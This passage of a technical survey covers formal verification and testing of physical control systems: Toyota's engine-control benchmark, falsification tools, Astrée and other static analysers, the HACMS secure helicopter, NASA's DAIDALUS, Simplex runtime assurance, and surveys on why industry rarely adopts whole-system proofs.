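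The proof assumes only limits on the track's slopes and curves, so a railway can insert its own track and train data later and keep the guarantee. The verified controller can also supervise an unverified one, stepping in only when the train might otherwise overshoot. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System*, a 2023 account of the project, reports no overshoot in any scenario the team checked, but mentions gaps between the research and what industry would find useful. Kabra (2023) labels the case study "Human Effort Intensive" in the slides *Train Verification and Control Envelope Synthesis*.

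### Skill, effort or modelling?

The competition's separate category for theorem provers shows how much their results depend on human help. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, gave KeYmaera X eight problems from earlier case studies on trains, aircraft and robots. With proof scripts written by people, it proved all eight, in 9 seconds on average. Without help it proved five, the same number as in 2025. On 141 smaller problems with nonlinear equations, the number it proved without help rose from 59 to 85.

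In the same category, users of another prover, HHLPy, verified a water tank whose valve has several settings. No single invariant worked for the whole system, so they divided the motion into three cases and wrote invariants for each. HHLPy needed these invariants to start, but then proved the remaining statements, more than 690 of them, automatically.

The skill required seems to have limited wider use of human-guided theorem proving more than the amount of work did. A lot of manual work can be worthwhile for a system intended for all large aircraft, even if it isn't for a controller that runs a single factory. But Mitsch and colleagues write that a serious verification team may need experts in robotics, control theory, software engineering, logic and real algebraic geometry, and few companies employ all of these. Mitsch and Platzer, who develop KeYmaera X, co-wrote both ACAS X proofs and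 the 2022 train proof.

Modelling limited what these proofs guaranteed and kept creating new work for the experts, though it did not prevent any of them. After the first ACAS X proof, the experts had to add later advice and then a manoeuvring intruder, and they had to extend the train proofs to cover slopes and slow brakes. Some of the earlier work can be reused. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to replace one description of an ACAS X safe region with an equivalent one without repeating the whole safety proof. Adding a new physical effect is harder because someone usually has to find a new invariant or bound.

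## What happened when Toyota offered its engine-control models for verification?

People who develop verification tools devised most of the problems described so far. The best-documented test from industry began in 2014, when Toyota engineers published three models of an engine controller as a challenge to researchers. By 2015 a university team had proved key requirements for the simplest model. The most realistic model still seems to have no proof.

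### The obstacles Toyota described

Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues, all at Toyota's technical centre in the United States, set out the difficulties in a position paper, *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems*. They explain that a modern car has more than 70 networked computers, and that engineers design the control software with models. One model describes the physical process, called the plant, and another the controller. Engineers usually draw both in Simulink, a commercial block-diagram language, and simulate them together.

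Jin and colleagues accept that simulation cannot guarantee a design without faults. But they list several obstacles to proving anything about an industrial design:

- Requirements usually exist only in natural language. Some are as general as "reduce exhaust gas emissions", and often nobody has worked out what that means for a particular component.
- Simulink models often lack a formal semantics, meaning an exact mathematical definition of what each diagram does. Without one, a tool has nothing definite to prove things about.
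- Plant models contain look-up tables, delays of varying length, and black boxes, which engineers can run but whose equations they cannot see.

Jin and colleagues write that for highly complex industrial systems it is "nearly impossible" to replace such a model with a simpler over-approximation that is both accurate and sound. They therefore asked researchers for methods that require only simulating a design.

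### Three models of one engine

In 2014 Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues published *Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark*, which gave researchers something concrete to work on. The controller decides how much fuel to inject so that the ratio of air to fuel stays near 14.7, where the catalytic converter works best. It has four modes:

- In startup mode, the oxygen sensor in the exhaust is too cold to be accurate, so the controller calculates the fuel from the airflow alone.
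- In normal mode, it also corrects the fuel using the sensor's readings.
- In power mode, which begins when the throttle opens past 70 degrees, it aims for a ratio of 12.5 and ignores the sensor. It returns to normal mode when the throttle falls below 50 degrees.
- In sensor-failure mode, it ignores the sensor permanently.

The three models describe this engine in decreasing detail.

| Model | Form | What it contains |
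|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulink diagram | Look-up tables, a variable delay in the exhaust, fuel that collects on the intake walls |
| 2 | Hybrid automaton with 6 variables | No tables, delay or wall fuel; nonlinear equations; a controller that updates at fixed intervals |
| 3 | Hybrid automaton with 5 variables | Polynomial equations only; a controller that acts continuously |

The delay is the time exhaust gas takes to reach the sensor. It ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, depending on the engine's speed and air intake. To predict the next readings exactly, a model must track all the gas on its way to the sensor. Jin and colleagues note that this strictly requires infinitely many variables.

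Look-up tables cause a different problem, because a precise analysis has to treat every cell of a table as a separate mode. Overlaying Model 1's tables gives a grid of 30 cells, so the controller's four modes can become as many as 120.

Jin and colleagues simplified the models by hand and don't guarantee that the simpler ones are faithful. For example, the airflow past the throttle depends on √(p − p²), where p is the intake pressure in bars. Model 3 replaces this with the polynomial −2.3421p² + 2.7799p − 0.3273. At the engine's starting pressure of 0.9833, the polynomial gives 0.142, 11% higher than the original expression's 0.128. Conservative linearisation would add a disturbance to cover this error, but Model 3 doesn't have one. Proving a property of Model 3 therefore doesn't prove it for Model 2, let alone for the engine.

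The benchmark also supplied what industrial designs usually lack, a list of formal requirements. Jin and colleagues wrote them in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. Let μ be the relative error in the air–fuel ratio, so that μ = 0.02 means 2% too high. One requirement is

□(rise or fall → □₍₁,₅₎ |μ| < 0.02)

The box means "always". Whenever the driver suddenly opens or closes the throttle, the error must be below 2% from 1 to 5 seconds afterwards. The 5 seconds is half the shortest period between throttle pulses. Other requirements limit the largest error, the average error, and the errors in power mode and after a sensor failure. Jin and colleagues based them on published work about engine control and warn that they give only a general idea of real requirements.

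### A proof for the simplest model

*Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge* (Duggirala, Fan and colleagues, 2015) reported the first verification of any model in the benchmark. The team used C2E2, a tool from the University of Illinois, on Model 3.

C2E2 builds its proofs from simulations. It simulates the system from one starting state, with guaranteed limits on the numerical error, then widens the result into a flowpipe that contains every run starting nearby. A discrepancy function sets the width by bounding how far apart neighbouring runs can move. Suppose the distance between any two runs at least halves every second. If a simulation starts at a ratio of 14.7, every run that starts within 0.1 of it is within 0.05 of it one second later. If the flowpipe is too wide to settle whether the requirement holds, the tool divides the starting set into smaller pieces and tries again.

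Users of earlier versions of C2E2 had to find the discrepancy function themselves. Duggirala and colleagues added an algorithm that computes one during the simulation from the derivatives of the system's equations. C2E2 then proved seven of the ten properties they tried, including a version of the 2% requirement above. Each proof took 10 to 12 minutes and about 50 simulations. The tool refuted the other three, which were stricter, in less than a minute each. Flow*, the Taylor-model tool, could not verify the same model.

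The proofs depend on several restrictions:

- They cover 20 seconds of driving.
- They cover two driving patterns. In one, the engine starts and enters normal mode between 9.00 and 9.01 seconds later. In the other, it goes on to power mode and then back to normal. Neither pattern includes a sensor failure.
- They leave out the requirement on average error, because C2E2 cannot handle integrals.

The running times also exclude the human work that Fan, Duggirala and colleagues (2015) describe in *Progress on powertrain verification challenge with C2E2*. They redrew the Simulink model by hand as a state machine, then encoded it directly in C2E2's internal format because the tool could not read it. The tool could not read tables of coefficients either, so they wrote part of the simulation code in C++. They encoded each driving pattern separately, and they tested several settings before deciding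 that the tool should change its coordinate system every 3,000 steps. Any mistake in the hand-written code could have made the verified model different from Toyota's.

### Attempts on the harder models

Two years later, some of the same researchers analysed Model 2 by accepting a weaker guarantee. In *DRYVR*, Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) argue that it is usually infeasible to extract clean equations from the mix of code, diagrams and tables that engineers use. Their tool, DryVR, needs an explicit description only of the switches between modes. It treats the motion within each mode as a black box and learns the discrepancy function from simulations.

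DryVR took 217 seconds to conclude that Model 2 is safe for the described driving patterns. It checked that the air-fuel ratio stays between 14.6 and 14.8 after 4 seconds in normal mode, and between 12.4 and 12.6 after 4 seconds in power mode. The first range is narrower than Toyota's 2%, but the engine has 4 seconds to reach it instead of 1.

The conclusion holds only if the learned discrepancy function is correct. Fan and colleagues tested such functions on 1,000 fresh simulations per mode. Across all their examples, functions learned from more than 20 simulations were correct at over 99.9% of the points they checked, which is strong evidence but not a proof.

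Toyota's engineers also tried to adapt the benchmark for tools that handle linear systems. *Piecewise-Affine Approximations for a Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark* (Deshmukh, Ito and colleagues, 2015), a collaboration with the software company Maplesoft, divides the state space into regions and replaces the nonlinear equations with linear ones in each region. It holds the throttle and the engine speed constant, which leaves four variables.

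One of the two methods splits the whole space into simple shapes. With 1,968 regions, the air–fuel ratio differed from the original model's by 0.96 on average, while a 2% tolerance allows only 0.29. With 99 regions, some of the linear equations were unstable and the error grew without limit. The other method approximates each nonlinear expression separately. It reduced the average error to 0.17 with up to 28,000 regions, and to 0.04 with up to 1.8 × 10¹⁵ regions.

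Most of those regions are probably empty, and a tool could construct only the regions that the system enters. But Deshmukh and colleagues left the conversion to SpaceEx's format for later. They compared the models by simulating them from ten random starting states and did not report a reachability proof.

Researchers have made more progress on the meaning of Simulink diagrams. *The Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems Toolset* (2017) describes a program that translates Toyota's Simulink model into the language of Isabelle, a theorem prover. Isabelle processed the translation in about 15 seconds, and the whole model became a formula 8,338 characters long. *Mars 2.0* (2024) presents a translation of a simpler model from the benchmark into a formal language for hybrid systems. Neither project proved Toyota's requirements, but in both, simulations of the translated model matched Simulink's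 own. This makes a translation error less likely, though nobody can prove the translation correct without an agreed definition of what the original diagram means.

The delays remained a problem. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) reviewed nine verification tools, including C2E2, Flow* and SpaceEx, for another automotive problem. None of them supported delays in a system's equations.

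### What the 98% means

The strongest result for Model 1 is statistical. In *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark*, Roohi, Wang and colleagues (2017) report that the desired properties hold for at least 98% of the possible initial operating conditions. They generated C++ code from the Simulink design, so they did not have to simplify the design or define its meaning. The code handles the delays and look-up tables as it would in any other simulation.

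A summary of their *Statistical Verification of the Toyota Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark poster* explains the procedure. They chose the engine speed and the parameters of the input signal at random, simulated the engine, and checked the properties. They repeated this until a hypothesis test supported the conclusion. The result involves two separate probabilities:

- If someone picks an operating condition at random in the same way, the properties hold with a probability of at least 98%.
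- The probability that the test led to a wrong conclusion is at most 0.1%.

The 98% figure means that up to one operating condition in 50 could still violate the properties. It does not show which conditions those are or how serious the violations would be. It also depends on how the researchers chose the conditions. Violations could be more common on the road if drivers often use the engine in ways that the random choice rarely produced.

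Such a method cannot easily replace a proof, because supporting a very high pass rate takes many simulations. If every simulation passes, about 342 are enough to support a pass rate of at least 98% with a 0.1% chance of error, because 0.98³⁴² is about 0.001. Supporting a pass rate of at least 99.9999% takes about 6.9 million simulations, which at 5 seconds each would take more than a year on one computer.

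*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a statistical test of whether Toyota's simplified model behaves enough like the detailed one. Jin and colleagues had asked for checks of this kind in 2014. Because the test is statistical, it still allows for rare differences between the models.

### Turning a requirement into a number

Toyota's engineers favoured falsification, which uses optimisation to search for a simulation that violates the specification. To guide the search, falsification tools calculate each run's robustness, a number that measures how far the run is from violating the specification and is negative if the run violates it. Random simulation only shows whether a run passed or failed, so it gives no hint about where to look next.

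The thermostat shows how this works. Its temperature must always stay between 18 and 22 degrees, so the robustness of a run is the smallest distance between the temperature and either limit. Suppose the delay in switching can vary:

- With a delay of 0.2 minutes, the temperature peaks at 21.57 degrees and the robustness is 0.43.
- With a delay of 0.3 minutes, it is 0.14.
- With a delay of 0.4 minutes, it is −0.14, and the search has found a violation.

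An optimiser only needs the number to get smaller as delays get longer. In more complicated requirements, "always" takes the smallest value over time, "eventually" takes the largest, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. The optimiser doesn't need the system's equations, so this method works on look-up tables, delays and black boxes.

Jin and colleagues ran S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification tool, on eight requirements for each of their three models, with a limit of 1,000 simulations per requirement. The searches that ran to the limit took 65 to 93 minutes on Model 1 and less than 20 minutes on Model 2. S-TaLiRo found no violation of seven requirements, but in all three models it found a violation of the eighth in the first simulation.

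That requirement gives the engine 1 second to return to within 2% of the target ratio after leaving power mode. At the switch, the target jumps from 12.5 to 14.7, which leaves the ratio 15% too low. The controller failed to recover in time in every simulation S-TaLiRo ran. Toyota would have to decide whether to improve the controller or allow it more time. Duggirala and colleagues did not include this requirement among the ten properties they checked with C2E2.

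Since all three models gave the same results, Jin and colleagues suggest their simplifications may be reasonable, but they say only a more rigorous comparison could confirm this.

### Larger engine models

In *Using S-TaLiRo on Industrial Size Automotive Models*, Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos (2015) applied falsification to a commercial engine model with at least 56 variables, and possibly more inside its black-box components. They looked for unnecessary gear changes, in which the car shifts from second gear to first and back within 3 seconds. The S-TaLiRo tool could vary 34 numbers, which set the throttle, the brake and the slope of the road over 100 seconds of driving.

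The first attempts failed because the robustness measures gave the optimiser too little guidance. A gear is a whole number, so a run that almost caused a gear change can look the same as one that came nowhere near it. With one of the measures, the optimiser did no better than random search. Hoxha and colleagues then measured how close the car was to the conditions for the next gear change, which they had to estimate because they couldn't see the exact ones in the model. After 51 simulations and 29 minutes, S-TaLiRo found a run in which the car stayed in first gear for only 2.81 seconds. So falsification also needs expert adjustment, but it worked on a model that would be very difficult for reachability analysis.

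Yamaguchi, Kaga and colleagues (2016) used Breach, which comes from the University of California, Berkeley, in a test on production software. Their paper, *Combining Requirement Mining, Software Model Checking and Simulation-Based Verification*, used a Toyota engine simulation whose controller has 300,000 lines of C code. Yamaguchi had earlier used a software model checker, which exhaustively examines a program's possible states, on a single controller module. That took 560 minutes of human work, half of it spent finding out whether the failures reported for the module could occur in the complete system.

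In the new method, Breach first uses simulations to estimate the range of each input that the module receives. The model checker then looks for failures within those ranges. Finally, Breach searches for a simulation of the whole engine in which one of these failures occurs. Before Yamaguchi and colleagues added the ranges, the model checker reported a failure at an atmospheric pressure of 3.5 bar, more than three times the pressure at sea level. With the ranges, it reported one at 1 bar.

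They tested the method on a fault they had planted in the controller, which appeared only when other modules were in a particular combination of states. The method found it over 20 minutes faster than falsification alone. But the ranges come from simulations, so they may be too narrow. For example, the estimated upper limit on engine speed was 5,310.9 revolutions per minute, so the model checker would miss a failure that occurs only above that speed.

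### Requirements from simulations

Estimating these ranges is a simple form of requirement mining, which Jin and colleagues proposed to address the shortage of formal requirements. An engineer writes a template with a blank, such as "the error is always below __ after 1 second". A program fills in the blank with the strictest value that fits the available simulations. A falsification tool then searches for a run that violates the completed requirement. If it finds one, the program adds that run to its data and fills in the blank again. When the tool finds no more violations, the engineer has a candidate requirement. In the position paper, Jin and colleagues report that this worked on a fairly complicated industrial design.

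A requirement mined this way describes what the design does, which may not be what it should do. If a faulty controller lets the error reach 8%, the program will propose a limit just above 8%, and an engineer has to notice that the limit is too generous. Jin and colleagues expected engineers to review and refine the candidate requirements for use in later stages of a project or in later versions of the design. A mined requirement can then at least show that a new version behaves differently from the old one.

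### When the search finds nothing

Toyota's engine model is still a standard problem for falsification tools. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at Toyota, describes a competition among eight of these tools, though not all of them attempted every problem. The competition's three requirements for the engine model set limits of 0.7% or 0.8%. The corresponding limits in Toyota's original 2014 requirements were 2%, 5% and 20%, so a model that violates the competition's requirements may still meet Toyota's.

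The tools have become very good at finding some violations. For the requirement on sudden throttle changes, random testing found none in ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations each. GLLMPro, a new tool in which the language model GPT-5 proposes the inputs, found a violation in all ten trials, after 1.3 simulations on average. The benchmark has been public since 2014, so GPT-5 may have learned about it in training. But ForeSee, which uses a more conventional search, also found a violation every time, after 2.5 simulations on average.

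The requirement for power mode shows how misleading an unsuccessful search can be. Some tools found a violation in every trial, while others never found one. Part-X, one of the unsuccessful methods, also estimates the share of possible inputs that would violate the requirement, and its upper bound on that share, with 95% confidence, was zero. Yet the competition's organisers confirmed the violations that other tools found. These violations probably lie in a region of the input space too small for Part-X's sampling to detect. A sound method could not have declared the requirement satisfied, however small that region is.

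## Which formal methods did industry adopt, and why those?

Toyota's most detailed engine model still seems to have no proof, but other companies and agencies use formal methods in real products. Airbus proves properties of its flight software, and NASA has proved the core of a program that helps unmanned aircraft stay clear of other traffic. Hardly any of this work proves that a complete controller keeps a realistic physical process safe. The proofs usually cover the software alone, or a small algorithm whose physics is simple. Another approach, runtime assurance, leaves the main controller unproven and adds a monitor that can take control from it.

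### Static analysis of flight code

Many faults in a control program have nothing to do with physics. The program may divide by zero, read past the end of an array, or produce a number too large for the processor to store. A static analyser looks for such faults by examining the code without running it. If a sound analyser reports no possible faults of a certain kind, the program has none of that kind.

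Sound analysers work by over-approximation, like reachability tools. Suppose the thermostat's program smooths out noise in the sensor readings by repeatedly calculating

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × latest reading

The analyser has no model of the room, so it allows for any reading the sensor can report, say from −40 to 60 degrees. If the old average is in that range, the new one cannot be lower than 0.9 × (−40) + 0.1 × (−40) = −40 or higher than 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 60 = 60. The range is therefore an inductive invariant, and the average can never become too large to store.

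Leaving out the physics makes the proof easier and more durable. The range from −40 to 60 includes every reading that any room could produce, so the proof still holds if the owner installs a stronger heater or somebody breaks a window. But the analyser cannot prove that the temperature stays between 18 and 22 degrees, because its calculation always allows the next reading to be 60.

In 2003, Astrée, an analyser that began at the École normale supérieure in Paris, proved that the 132,000 lines of C in the A340 airliner's primary flight control software have no run-time errors of this kind. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, reported in 2024 that Airbus verifies safety-critical avionics software with Astrée, Fluctuat, which bounds rounding errors, and Frama-C, with which engineers can prove that C code meets a written specification. This is routine industrial use, but the proofs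 do not show that the aircraft flies safely.

### Model checkers for controllers

Engineers can also check a controller before anyone writes the final code. Simulink Design Verifier, a commercial product from the maker of Simulink, analyses a controller's diagram to find inputs that violate a requirement or prove that there are none. The analysis suits a controller's logic, such as its rules for switching between modes.

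However, the tool handles only models that run in fixed time steps. It does not support the blocks engineers use to represent continuous motion, including integrators, transfer functions and state-space equations. An engineer could use it to prove that a thermostat never runs the heater and the air conditioning together, but would first have to remove the model of the room from the diagram. The temperature could then take any value, so the tool might report failures at temperatures the room can never reach. Yamaguchi and colleagues had this problem at Toyota, where a software model checker reported a failure at an impossible atmospheric pressure.

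### A helicopter that resisted hackers

In 2012, DARPA, the US military's research agency, began its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which tested what proofs about software could achieve. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the goal as vehicle software without the kinds of bugs that hackers exploit. One team worked on two aircraft, a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots.

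A Red Team of professional hackers, with full access to the source code, first attacked the original versions and took control of the quadcopter in flight. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team compromised the helicopter within an hour.

The researchers then rebuilt much of the software. They wrote new components in Ivory, a programming language that prevents common memory errors. On the computer that communicates with the ground, they installed seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof that it isolates programs from each other except where the design connects them. They also wrote a formal model of the whole architecture, analysed it, and used it to generate the code that connects the components.

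By the end of the first phase, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. Fisher and colleagues list three properties that the team proved:

- The software is memory safe, so attacks that rely on memory errors do not work.
- It drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- If a valid message reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

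The Red Team spent six weeks on this version and could not break in. In the next phase, the researchers gave the Red Team full control of the Linux system that ran the quadcopter's camera software. The attackers destroyed the camera application during a flight but could not disturb anything the quadcopter needed to keep flying. They also failed to break out of the corresponding part of the helicopter's software. DARPA's case study *HACMS* describes a repeat of the helicopter attack in flight, with two test pilots aboard. The attack failed again, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

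The tests were demanding because the attackers knew the design and, in the later tests, started from inside the machine. DARPA writes that nobody has yet hacked the system. The Red Team's final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, is slightly more cautious and calls the aircraft resilient "against most forms of attack". The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and no software can stop an attacker from jamming the radio. The helicopter's flight computer also kept a commercial operating system that had no proof. Boeing's engineers rewrote only that computer's outer control loops and input and output code. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the computer running seL4 stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

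None of the three properties is about flying. A memory-safe autopilot can still fly the aircraft into a hill, and the team deliberately allowed an authorised operator to give any command, including one that would destroy the aircraft. In the last phase they came closer to physical safety with a geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Fisher and colleagues report a proof that the helicopter's geofence code meets its specification. This proof about the code does not show that the helicopter can turn back in time in a strong wind, because that also depends on physics.

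HACMS was a research demonstration, and its methods have spread slowly. Fisher writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that its success led to a clause in a US defence law ordering the Department of Defense to study such tools. DARPA has since applied them to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Aviation Week reports that DARPA's director asked companies at an aircraft maintenance conference to help introduce the methods, and that the agency was still developing tools and training for them. Thirteen years after HACMS began, the Air Force's Reaper drones were only about to test software of this kind, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*. But Boeing's engineers made the changes to the helicopter themselves, with some support from the researchers, so people other than a tool's developers can learn to use these methods, at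 least on a well-funded project.

### An algorithm with simple physics

NASA's DAIDALUS software does include some physics. Pilots have to stay "well clear" of other aircraft, but the pilot of an unmanned aircraft cannot look out of the window. DAIDALUS turns this rule into mathematics. In a common setting, two aircraft are too close if all of the following are true:

- Their altitudes differ by no more than 450 feet.
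- If both continued in a straight line, they would pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- A measure of the time left, τ, is 35 seconds or less.

The formula for τ is

τ = (r² − D²) / (rc)

where r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, c is the speed at which that distance is shrinking, and D is 4,000 feet. If two aircraft at the same altitude head straight for each other with a closing speed of 300 feet per second, τ reaches 35 seconds when they are about 11,850 feet apart. Without D, τ would simply be distance divided by speed. Two aircraft that were drifting together slowly could then get very close before τ fell to 35 seconds.

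DAIDALUS predicts when two aircraft will become too close and computes which headings, speeds and altitudes would prevent this. It assumes that each aircraft keeps its current velocity, and it repeats the calculation as new data arrive. With constant velocities, it only has to solve a quadratic equation to find when two aircraft will come within a certain distance. NASA researchers used PVS, a general-purpose theorem prover, to prove the core algorithms correct for all positions and velocities.

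The US industry standard for detect-and-avoid equipment, DO-365, includes DAIDALUS as a reference implementation. But the proofs cover only the calculation, so they do not guarantee that the aircraft will stay apart if the intruder turns a second later or the remote pilot responds too slowly. Jeannin and colleagues included the pilot's delayed response in their ACAS X proof, and Cleaveland and colleagues added a manoeuvring intruder, but both proofs required far more than quadratic equations.

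### Runtime assurance

Most advanced controllers have no safety proof. Runtime assurance lets engineers use such a controller anyway by adding a simpler, trusted controller and a monitor that switches between the two. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture.

In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues show how a proof can determine when to switch from an unproven advanced controller to a provably safe baseline controller. Before the machine runs, the designer finds a barrier certificate for it under the baseline controller. The states where the certificate is zero or negative make up the recoverable region. If the baseline controller takes over anywhere in that region, it can keep the machine safe from then on.

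While the machine is running, the monitor does the following at regular intervals:

1. It measures the current state.
2. It computes an over-approximation of the states that the machine could reach before the next check under the advanced controller.
3. If all of these states are in the recoverable region, it leaves the advanced controller in charge.
4. Otherwise, it hands over to the baseline controller immediately.

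The car from the discussion of control barrier functions can brake at 5 metres per second squared. With B = v²/10 − d, when it is travelling at 20 metres per second, it is in the recoverable region if the obstacle is at least 40 metres away. The monitor has to act before the car reaches that limit, because the car might speed up before the next check. If the monitor checks every half-second and the car can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, the car could cover 10.25 metres between checks and reach 21 metres per second, at which speed it needs 44.1 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore brake if the obstacle is less than 54.35 metres away. Checking every tenth of a second reduces this distance to 42.8 metres, so the advanced controller can stay in control closer to the obstacle.

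This combination uses each method where it works best. The reachability analysis covers only a fraction of a second, so its errors have little time to grow. The barrier certificate covers unlimited time, but only for the simple controller. The advanced controller can be arbitrarily complicated, provided the monitor accounts for every command it might give. The guarantee still depends on accurate measurements and a correct model of the machine. Yang and colleagues applied the method to a water-tank pump and a car that stops at stop signs, both research examples rather than products.

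Industry uses protective monitors without barrier certificates. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of nuclear plants, where engineers define safe limits on pressure, temperature and flow, and a separate protection system enforces them.

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system in F-16 fighters is an especially clear case. A pilot who becomes disoriented, or loses consciousness in a hard turn, can fly a working aircraft into the ground. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it automatically rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If this recovery is about to become impossible and the pilot has not reacted, the system carries it out and then returns control. The pilot is the advanced controller in the Simplex architecture, and the recovery is the baseline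 controller. The US Air Force began to use the system in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

The system's approval relied on simulations and flight tests, and does not seem to have included a formal proof of the complete system. Such a proof would have had to cover nonlinear aerodynamics, errors in the map, and errors in the aircraft's estimate of its own position. Proving the system safe would also not have been enough for the Air Force, because fighter pilots sometimes fly very low on purpose and would not accept a system that intervened too early.

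### Why proofs of whole systems stayed rare

Formal methods may be more common in industry than they seem. In *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, Miller draws on experience at the avionics company Rockwell Collins to argue that many successes go unnoticed because people still associate the term "formal methods" with early prototypes rather than the tools that developed from them. Static analysers fit this description well. Hybrid-system verification probably does not, because even people who use formal methods report using them very little for physical systems.

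For *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) surveyed 216 people between August 2017 and March 2019, 180 of whom had applied formal methods in at least one field. Respondents had used formal methods least for dynamical systems, which are models of how quantities such as speed or temperature change over time. More respondents planned to reduce their use of formal methods for these models than to increase it, while for other kinds of model the two numbers were almost equal.

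Gleirscher and Marmsoler suggest two explanations. The first is that most respondents were software and systems engineers, who rarely analyse physical processes. The second is that the methods for physical systems may be less well known, less developed and less well supported by tools. The survey data cannot show which explanation matters more. The respondents also may not be typical, since Gleirscher and Marmsoler estimate a response rate of only 1 to 2%.

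The respondents considered scalability the toughest obstacle for formal methods in general, followed by skills. Those who had used formal methods in practice were more concerned about scalability than those who had not, so the concern is unlikely to be just outsiders' prejudice.

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, by Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, asked 130 leading experts what limits wider use in industry. Each could choose up to 12 answers. The table shows some of the results.

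| Limiting factor | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and no professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Poor integration into industrial design processes | 66.9% |
| Steep learning curve | 63.8% |
| Poor integration into certification | 46.9% |
| Formal methods address only a small part of all problems | 36.9% |
| High cost with no immediate benefit | 26.9% |
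| Other approaches to software quality work better | 13.1% |

Most of these experts have built their careers on formal methods, so they may be too ready to blame engineers' training and reluctant to admit that another approach works better. *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* is closer to the potential users, as it questioned 31 people at nine US aerospace organisations, including Boeing, NASA and the FAA. It also found that the main barriers were education, tools and practical matters such as contracts, schedules and changes of staff. However, according to a summary of the survey, the organisers chose people with a known interest in formal methods, so it has some of the same bias.

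Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, asked when proofs are worth the effort. They interviewed 30 people who prove programs correct and analysed 29 of the interviews. In those, 22 people said that it depends on how critical the software is, and 11 said that proofs are practical only when the requirements are well defined. Most of the projects concerned ordinary software, such as cryptography and operating systems, but requirements are even harder to define well for machines that deal with the physical world.

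The requirement that a program must not divide by zero applies to every program, so nobody has to write it specially for each one. A requirement for the behaviour of a car or an aircraft takes much more work to write. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) reports that industry still mostly specifies behaviour in natural language. It describes an attempt by Webster and colleagues to check an unmanned aircraft against Britain's Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words. Webster's team formalised three short passages, such as the rule that two aircraft meeting head-on must both turn right. Sogokon and colleagues consider it impractical to formalise the whole document.

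Engineers also have to maintain proofs when the design changes. Brugger and colleagues identify this as a major barrier with no mature solution, whereas respondents to Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey considered it the least difficult obstacle. The two results are compatible because the larger survey included users of highly automated methods. A company can rerun a static analyser every night, but someone has to repair a human-guided proof by hand, and users of theorem provers were among the most likely in that survey to call maintenance a tough problem.

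### What certification gives credit for

Gleirscher and Marmsoler report that safety standards do not require formal methods even for the most critical systems, and their respondents rated regulators as only a minor reason for using these methods. If regulators did demand a proof, a company might pay for it even if it was difficult.

Civil aviation gives some credit for proofs. DO-333, a supplement to the main aircraft software standard, DO-178C, lets a company use formal analysis instead of some of the usual tests and reviews. The supplement covers software, though, so a company has no equivalent established way to use a proof about how the aircraft moves. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that the FAA certifies only complete aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific aircraft.

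The existing methods also have an excellent record. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. Aircraft makers achieved this mainly with code reviews, static analysis and testing, and with very little formal verification. When Garavel and colleagues asked experts in the 2020 survey whether it is possible to design trustworthy systems without formal methods, 38% answered "definitely" or "probably", and several gave aircraft as an example.

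Proofs about code are therefore unlikely to prevent many more aircraft accidents, although they may make certification cheaper. Fisher and colleagues suggest that companies could redirect some of the large sums they spend on certification processes into proofs.

Bloomfield and Rushby trace the accidents that do happen to earlier stages, in which engineers identify hazards and write the safety requirements. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight control function called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor. The designers had not properly considered how likely or how dangerous a fault in that single sensor would be. Whole-system proofs could in principle help more here, since they connect the software to the aircraft's motion. The ACAS X work, for example, exposed advice that would have led to a near collision. But a proof of MCAS would not have helped if it had used a model in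 which the sensor always worked.

### The cost of skills and tools

Even where a proof would be valuable, few people know how to produce one. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. The work is also slow. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, took three person-years for 42,000 lines of code and proof combined. Facebook's static analyser Infer takes less than 10 minutes to check a code change, but it proves only that two kinds of error are absent. Companies have mostly preferred quick, limited guarantees like Infer's. In the 2020 survey, only 15% of the experts considered formal methods immediately profitable, while 59% expected them to pay off in the medium and long term.

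Whoever pays for a proof may not be the one who benefits from it. Fisher and colleagues note that society has traditionally not held software authors responsible for flaws in their code. They write that verification might become a very good investment if companies in some industries had to pay for the damage those flaws cause.

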